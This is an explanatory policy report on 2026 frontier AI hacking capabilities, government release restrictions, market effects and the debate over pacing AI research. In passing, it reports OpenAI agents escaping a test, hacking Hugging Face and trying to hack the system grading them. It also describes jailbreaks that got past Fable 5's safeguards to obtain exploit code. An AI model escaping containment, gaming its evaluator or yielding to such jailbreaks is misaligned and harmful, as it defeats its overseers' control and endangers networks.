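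*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones on real software and hardware, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

### The December test

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The simulated company followed many good security practices, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

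| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

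The conditions favored the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. The network had no defenders to notice the intrusion and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test therefore shows what someone could do with a stolen or unprotected copy of a model against a well-built network that nobody was watching. Even so, less than eight months passed between a model first beating a weak network and a model reliably beating a hardened one.

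Chinese models are further behind in hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this gap did not predict how soon an open-weight model would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 had not matched that jump by late July. It got about as far through a simulated corporate network as Opus 4.6, released in February, had on The Last Ones.

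### Can defenders use a head start?

The case for restricting such models is that if defenders get them first, they can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. AISI accordingly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. By this argument, a national lead is useful for safety even if nobody slows down, as long as defenders use the months it gives them.

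A few months is plenty of time to deal with a single flaw. Anthropic reports that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. The software industry customarily waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The whole process takes about two months.

The problem is the number of flaws. Anthropic expects its scan of open-source software to find nearly 3,900 serious ones. Maintainers patched 75 in the 45 days after the announcement, or about 50 a month. The table shows how many of the 3,900 they could fix at that pace, and at ten times that pace, before attackers had an equally capable tool. The estimates leave the last month and a half for users to install the patches.

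| Time until attackers have an equal tool | Fixed at 50 a month | Fixed at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI's low figure for the open-weight lag) | 125 (3%) | 1,250 (32%) |
| 7 months (AISI's high figure) | 275 (7%) | 2,750 (71%) |
| 11 months (scaling01's forecast for Chinese models) | 475 (12%) | All |
| 18 months (Graham's high estimate) | 825 (21%) | All |

At last spring's pace of fixing flaws, even an 18-month lead would have left most of them open. At ten times that pace, defenders would finish in a little over nine months. Some defenders could speed up that much, since Mozilla achieved more than a tenfold increase. No policy could make the lead ten times longer, so funding maintainers may improve security more than adding another month to the lead over China.

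The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. Anthropic probably missed some patches, and many maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a reported flaw. Companies can also repair their own code faster than volunteers can repair theirs. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. And attackers have exploited only 5% to 6% of known flaws, according to Just Security. At that rate, they would exploit roughly 200 of the 3,900, and maintainers could fix those in four months if they knew which ones to choose. But a model that makes flaws easier to exploit may raise that percentage.

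Patching accelerated. In October, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most servers run, fixed more than a thousand flaws, according to the head of the NCSC (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that time, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

The lead that matters is the time until an attacker has an equally capable tool, which can be much shorter or longer than the time until a rival company has one. GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI within weeks, but defenders kept their head start to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards held. However, at least one unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Theft can end a head start at any time, so a developer's security matters as much as its competitors' speed.

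### Objections to relying on the head start

A patch protects only the people who install it. Just Security notes that organizations have long taken weeks or months to install patches, while an AI system might exploit a new flaw within hours. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted by Goldstein, says that power plants and water systems often haven't been updated in years, because changing one part may cause others to fail. For these systems, a head start of six months or even two years may make little difference.

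Recent attacks also suggest that many criminals don't need a model like Mythos Preview. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and exploited only familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Withholding the best model and patching zero-days don't help against such attacks.

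Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. The reason, as Martin (2026) summarizes it in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, is that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake can try again, but a company's defensive agent may shut down the company's own network by mistake. Holley's optimism about Firefox may be justified for a single program with an expert staff but not for a hospital that runs hundreds of programs written by others.

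The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that restriction draws attention and money away from such defenses. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models lag by six to nine months, which would mean anyone could soon download the equivalent of Mythos Preview. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency in 2027. The objection is persuasive about the budget, but a government can both restrict a model and pay for patching. The Stimson Center also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

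The first Glasswing partners were mostly American, and European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organizations in the spring. The June expansion partly answered the Europeans' complaint, but Anthropic and Washington still decided who got protection. This gives allies that need the best defensive models a reason to stay close to the United States, but it also gives those that fear losing access a reason to use Chinese models they can run themselves.

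Restricting access may also concentrate power in a few companies. A Just Security article predicts that schools, hospitals and other organizations that cannot defend themselves will move to cloud services run by the few firms with early access to the best models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the largest cloud providers, were launch partners. Customers who moved would probably be safer, but the safety measure would have strengthened the market position of companies that helped carry it out, and a serious failure at one of them would affect many more people.

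### How China reacted

Many Chinese readers took Anthropic's claims seriously, although some in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of the company's politics. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated responses, describes the mood in the technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". An article in GeekPark, a publication for entrepreneurs, defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. A pseudonymous security researcher thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first. The same researcher said that half the people in the field should "jump into a river", then explained that this was an exaggeration.

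China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, were more alarmed. They pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as American ones, but that Chinese security companies had no access to Mythos Preview or to what the partners learned from it. Chinese defenders would have to find the flaws themselves and remain exposed for longer. The analysts also expected the gap between the two countries' security industries to widen.

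Their concern is reasonable but applies less to shared software than they suggest. When the maintainers of Linux publish a patch, a Chinese bank can install it as easily as an American one. China is more exposed through software that only Chinese companies make, which no Glasswing partner had reason to check. It is also more exposed between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a patch, when a hostile government that learned of the flaw could use it.

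Other commentators suspected commercial motives. Founder Park, a GeekPark affiliate, imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, saw both real caution and a way to justify higher prices before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The danger could be real even if Anthropic had such motives, and AISI's tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable.

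Founder Park also saw a threat to Chinese developers. If American companies stopped selling their best models openly, those developers could no longer distill the models and would find it harder even to learn how the models worked. Losing access could give them more reason to steal the models or develop the same abilities themselves.

By September, the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official had also warned about American AI models. Just Security had suggested in the spring that fear of such models might make Beijing work harder to catch up and also make it more willing to negotiate. The two reactions are compatible, and the episode alone gives little evidence of which is stronger.

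### How Washington used the episode

People who wanted the United States to stay ahead found a new argument in Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in its announcement that such abilities were "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead". In its May policy paper, it asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had built the model first. The Chinese government could then have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. This argument is stronger than most for a decisive lead because it concerns an ability that already exists. But officials in Beijing have better reason to make the same argument, because an American company did build the model first.

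Those who wanted more oversight instead pointed out that Anthropic had decided by itself whether to release the model, who would get it and when. Just Security's analysis credits the company with a promising start but argues that one developer's voluntary decision cannot protect anyone if the next developer chooses otherwise. Effective safeguards would have to cover every model with comparable abilities, including Chinese open-weight ones, and that would require domestic regulation and international negotiation.

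Critics of tighter control used the same facts to defend openness. The Stimson Center argued that a government able to block a model for safety reasons could also use that power to punish a company it disliked. In March, the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Some agencies got around that ban after April to test what Mythos Preview could do for defense.

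The administration changed the most. It had opposed most AI regulation but now faced an American product that could endanger American networks. Within weeks, officials were considering federal checks on new models before release. In June they introduced a review scheme, and ten days later they restricted two of Anthropic's models.

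## What happened when Washington restricted released models?

President Trump created the review scheme on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, after concerns about competitiveness had narrowed it. He was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also links the delay to fears that the order would hurt the United States in AI.

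### A voluntary review

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases the review on hacking ability:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
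3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, which could ease the shortage of people to fix those flaws.

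The government's CAISI had already completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations under agreements with developers that began in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for testing, and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a finished framework at a White House meeting.

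*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the reported contents of the administration's unpublished, voluntary rulebook. The rulebook covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have bound those.

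During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it. This matters for the US lead because it could slow research as well as the release, so the lost time would add up from one model to the next. The restriction has a safety purpose, since the OpenAI model that infiltrated Hugging Face was still unreleased.

### The directive of June 12

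Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, a week after the order. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department can send one without first issuing a public rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

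The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its business customers had a similar problem, because their software might call Fable 5 automatically on behalf of staff from many countries. Greenberg Traurig advised these customers to find every such connection and disable or reroute it.

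### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

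Other accounts make the problem sound more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that a team at Britain's AISI had announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of requests. Anthropic replied that no tester had completed a universal jailbreak.

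If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon report alone did not show that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. The British result gave officials a better reason to worry, because a universal jailbreak could have given the public access to something close to Mythos 5.

The two sides also disagreed about who was being unreasonable. Sacks said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" an easily resolved flaw. Amodei had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

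Anthropic obeyed but objected to the standard. It argued that every safeguard in the industry fails against some narrow jailbreak, so if one such failure justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

### What Anthropic agreed to

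On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what it changed and promised:

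- A new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.
- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Anthropic provides staff and compute for joint research and testing.
- Anthropic works with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

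The filter has a cost. It blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is what many customers buy the model for.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have debated the finding's severity using the same criteria.

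### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While the Anthropic models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI had already been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies got access on June 26. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved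 customers during cybersecurity review* quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued a binding export control directive | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
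| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then over 100 American organizations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| How long the public waited | About 18 days | 13 days |
| What came before general access | A new filter and security commitments | Technical testing and talks with OpenAI |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary. But Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against a public release without approval. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official later denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. The government's request carried more weight because it had just shut down a competitor's best product. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) calls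 the arrangement a licensing regime that Washington officially denied having.

### Competitors saw an opening

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. It marketed the open-weight model by promising access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

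Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to American policy. The advertising may well have been a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to develop. The directive could have affected when Z.ai released the model and how it sold it, but not whether the model existed. Fugu is a small model that coordinates other models, so it's a doubtful substitute for a frontier model.

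Customers began to plan for another shutdown. Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Kahn reports that European businesses in particular now thought it unwise to rely on American models for anything essential, and that more American companies were discussing open ones. But the most capable open models were Chinese, and switching to them carried its own political risk because Washington might later stop American companies from using them. Fortune (2026) noted that Europe had "no real answer" of its own.

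The directive also affected people who build American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American developers were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban bars most of the engineers from using their own best model. That overstates the effect, since some of those employees have become citizens. But a ban on foreign nationals can slow research in a way that an ordinary release delay does not. Anthropic does not seem to have said how much work it lost. Its staff could still use older models, and the full ban on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks, but a permanent rule could do the United States much more harm than the loss of a few weeks of sales.

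Defenders also lost time. Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer, although they kept access to Anthropic's other models.

### Did users switch?

The most detailed evidence on switching comes from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger's study of traffic on OpenRouter. The table gives shares of the tokens that users sent to models. The row for the five Chinese developers gives the combined share of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

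| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The data don't fully support the blogger's conclusion that Z.ai took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after the directive. The Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, and MiniMax alone lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, so much of Z.ai's gain may have come from users of other Chinese models. Anthropic's loss also looks large because the comparison starts the week Fable 5 came out. Compared with the week before the release, its share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew by about 23% because OpenRouter as a whole was growing.

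The daily figures also suggest that the new model mattered more than the shutdown. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so the zeros in the table should be closer to 1% or 2%. On Monday, June 15, with Fable 5 offline and GLM-5.2 not yet on OpenRouter, GLM-5.1 handled only 50 billion. Traffic jumped on June 16, when GLM-5.2 launched on OpenRouter at a tenth of Fable 5's price. The shutdown may still have had an effect, since GLM-5.1 was a poor replacement for Fable 5, but a cheap new model would probably have attracted users anyway.

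These data end before Fable 5 returned, so they cannot show whether anyone stayed away. Later figures from Ramp, a company that processes business payments, show that American businesses did not leave Anthropic in large numbers. *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives 43.8% for August.

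Fable 5 sold less well than Anthropic's overall figures might suggest. Two months after its release, it accounted for 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, and that share had stopped growing, according to Fortune (2026). The shutdown may have contributed, but price is a simpler explanation. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as the Opus models, and Opus 5, released in late July, soon overtook it in business spending. Anthropic also said that some users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and that its rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks carried "real costs". Anthropic's own safety measures may therefore have put off some customers.

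The clearest measured loss was temporary. The Financial Times reported in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered. FutureSearch forecast annualized revenue of $93 billion for May 2027 both before and after the directive. Anthropic also still attracted investors, pricing its first public share offering on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected after the directive.

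None of these figures shows foreign customers separately, and they had the most reason to leave. A European bank that cancels a planned project with Claude would not appear in Ramp's data, and companies may take years to change suppliers. The evidence rules out a rapid loss of American businesses, but not a gradual loss of customers abroad.

### Denial, leverage or rules

The usage data do not yet show that denying access to American AI drives customers to rivals, although Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the episode as proof that it does. Their argument is still plausible for longer or repeated bans. Forrester, a research company, judged the direct losses limited because Fable 5 had been available for only 72 hours, too briefly for businesses to build much on it. If the order had come six months later, it would have broken systems that customers relied on every day. The order also protected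 little if it only blocked tasks that other available models could perform, including Chinese ones outside Washington's control.

Anthropic built a stronger filter and promised closer cooperation in under three weeks, which shows how much leverage Washington has over an American company. Officials could present this as a success for government pressure, but the gain in safety is harder to establish. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new filter also targeted one known technique, while the greater danger was a universal jailbreak. Early government access to future safeguards may be more valuable than the filter, but Anthropic was already working with the government on testing before the directive.

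The evidence best supports predictable rules. Washington limited GPT-5.6, a powerful model, through a request from two offices, and no existing users were cut off. But the restriction still favored the 20 or so approved companies over their competitors, and neither OpenAI nor its customers knew in advance how the government would choose. They could have planned if they had known the criteria and deadlines.

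Predictable rules can be slower. A full 30-day review would have kept either model from the public for longer than the improvised restrictions did. Its advantage is that customers wait for a new product instead of losing one they have started to use. Developers can also prepare for a scheduled review and may be able to finish other work while it runs.

The August framework provides some of this predictability, but only to the companies that have read it. Foreign governments do not know whether they could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. They complained that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings (Stan, 2026, *A secret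 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill that would have a civilian agency run the oversight in public.

The White House has since added commitments on audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3, the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines for a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). None of this prevents the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one it sent on June 12.

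## Would slowing the frontier hand the lead to China?

The US government's restrictions in June delayed the release of finished models by two or three weeks, whereas pacing would slow the research that produces them. A leader that paced alone would keep losing ground to its rivals for as long as it did so. In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought this made a slowdown unworkable, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

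### How Amodei changed his position

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. He also argued that if all the companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian governments would carry on and nobody could stop them. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

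In June, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that Mythos Preview had shown the risks clearly enough to justify binding rules. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, but only for those dangers and with protections against political favoritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the essay on June 10. Two days later, the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models without such protections.

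Tests of this kind delay releases, so they reduce a country's lead only once. But Anthropic was already considering slowing research as well. On June 4 it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the same time, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

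### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the leading AI developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives.

The statement's signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research. They argue that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the 1,224 signatories were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

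The signatories did not all want the same thing. Mowshowitz collects many of their comments in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's". Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and wanted the extra time for interpretability research, independent audits and better ways to control AI.

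Ball's remark makes sense only if progress is about to speed up enormously, as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects. He wrote that several American companies are close to automating all of AI research, after which a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 could happen every 24 hours instead of every three to six months. On this view, a country could slow its developers a lot and still see faster progress than in 2026.

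Hammond said the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with one another and less so with China. He proposed an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield cooperation between competitors from antitrust law. The companies would fund an independent body to check their models and agree on rules for coordinated delays. He would leave "the China question" until the Americans had solved their own problem. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected the comparison. He thought the danger was already great enough for a developer to stop alone, and that each developer that stopped would make it easier for the next to do so.

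### The September essay

Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12 (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents cooperated, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

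He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from studying models that could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Current models can do both. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used it well.

His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take in strict order:

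1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this cooperation could break the law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

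The legal problem with the second step is antitrust, because competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons.

Sam Altman replied to Amodei within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI might not go public in 2026 because of the safety situation (凤凰网, 2026, *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁*). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace". Neither Beijing nor President Trump welcomed Amodei's plan.

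Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". This is partly because he wanted to slow China as well. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay called for Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips has since met part of the last demand.

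His position therefore changed less than the two essays' language suggests. In January he already wanted to hold China back with chip controls and use the time for safety. By September he thought the danger was closer and the time more useful, but he still had no way to make China stop. He needed the American lead to be long enough, or Chinese progress to slow along with American progress.

### A 14-day speed limit

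The follow-up essay of November 30 turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted safety talks with China without relaxing export controls.

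Anthropic also set itself a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait interrupts the loop in which each model immediately helps build the next.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85.

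The limit slows research very little at present. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, working with the old model for two more weeks sets the company back by about 2.3 days. That adds up to about a week a year if the company trains three such models. The same limit would slow research much more in the future Hammond describes. If each model could build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would make every step take 15 days.

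Even then, the total delay might be short. Häggström imagines that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits come to 84 days, less than the four-to-eight-month lead American models had over Chinese ones this summer. If all American developers adopted the rule, they could probably keep their lead even if China did not slow down. But the rule would gain only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

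### If China follows, could the United States slow down alone?

The essay *America First*, published soon after the employees' letter, starts from a tension between the common claim that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it and the equally common claim that Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slower American progress would also slow China, and Washington might not need a treaty.

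How much of its lead the United States would keep if it slowed down depends on how much China copies American models. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and both countries make one month's worth of progress each month. American developers then cut their speed in half. If a fixed share *d* of China's progress depends on American models, that part also slows by half, while the rest continues as before. China then makes 1 − *d*/2 months of progress each month, and the American lead after a year is 6 × *d* months.

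| Share of China's progress that depends on American models | China's progress in a year | American lead after a year | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months' worth | None | 1 year |
| 20% | 10.8 months' worth | 1.2 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 9 months' worth | 3 months | 2 years |
| 80% | 7.2 months' worth | 4.8 months | 5 years |

The table measures the lead in months of full-speed progress. Testing bodies would publish larger lags, because they usually count the time since an American model had the same score, and a slower leader takes longer to make the same progress. At a share of 80%, the published lag would rise from 6 to 9.6 months even though the real gap had shrunk.

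A year at half speed adds only six months for safety work, so gaining the full year that Amodei wants would take the United States two years at half speed. If it started with a six-month lead, it would still be level or ahead at the end only if the share were at least 50%. The minimum share would be 67% with a four-month lead and 33% with an eight-month lead. Gaining two extra years would take four years at half speed and, with a six-month lead, would require a share of at least 75%.

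These figures are probably too favorable to the United States for two reasons. China would have less to copy as the gap closed, so the share would fall. The effect of a slowdown would also be delayed, because Chinese developers could keep learning for months from American models that were already better than their own.

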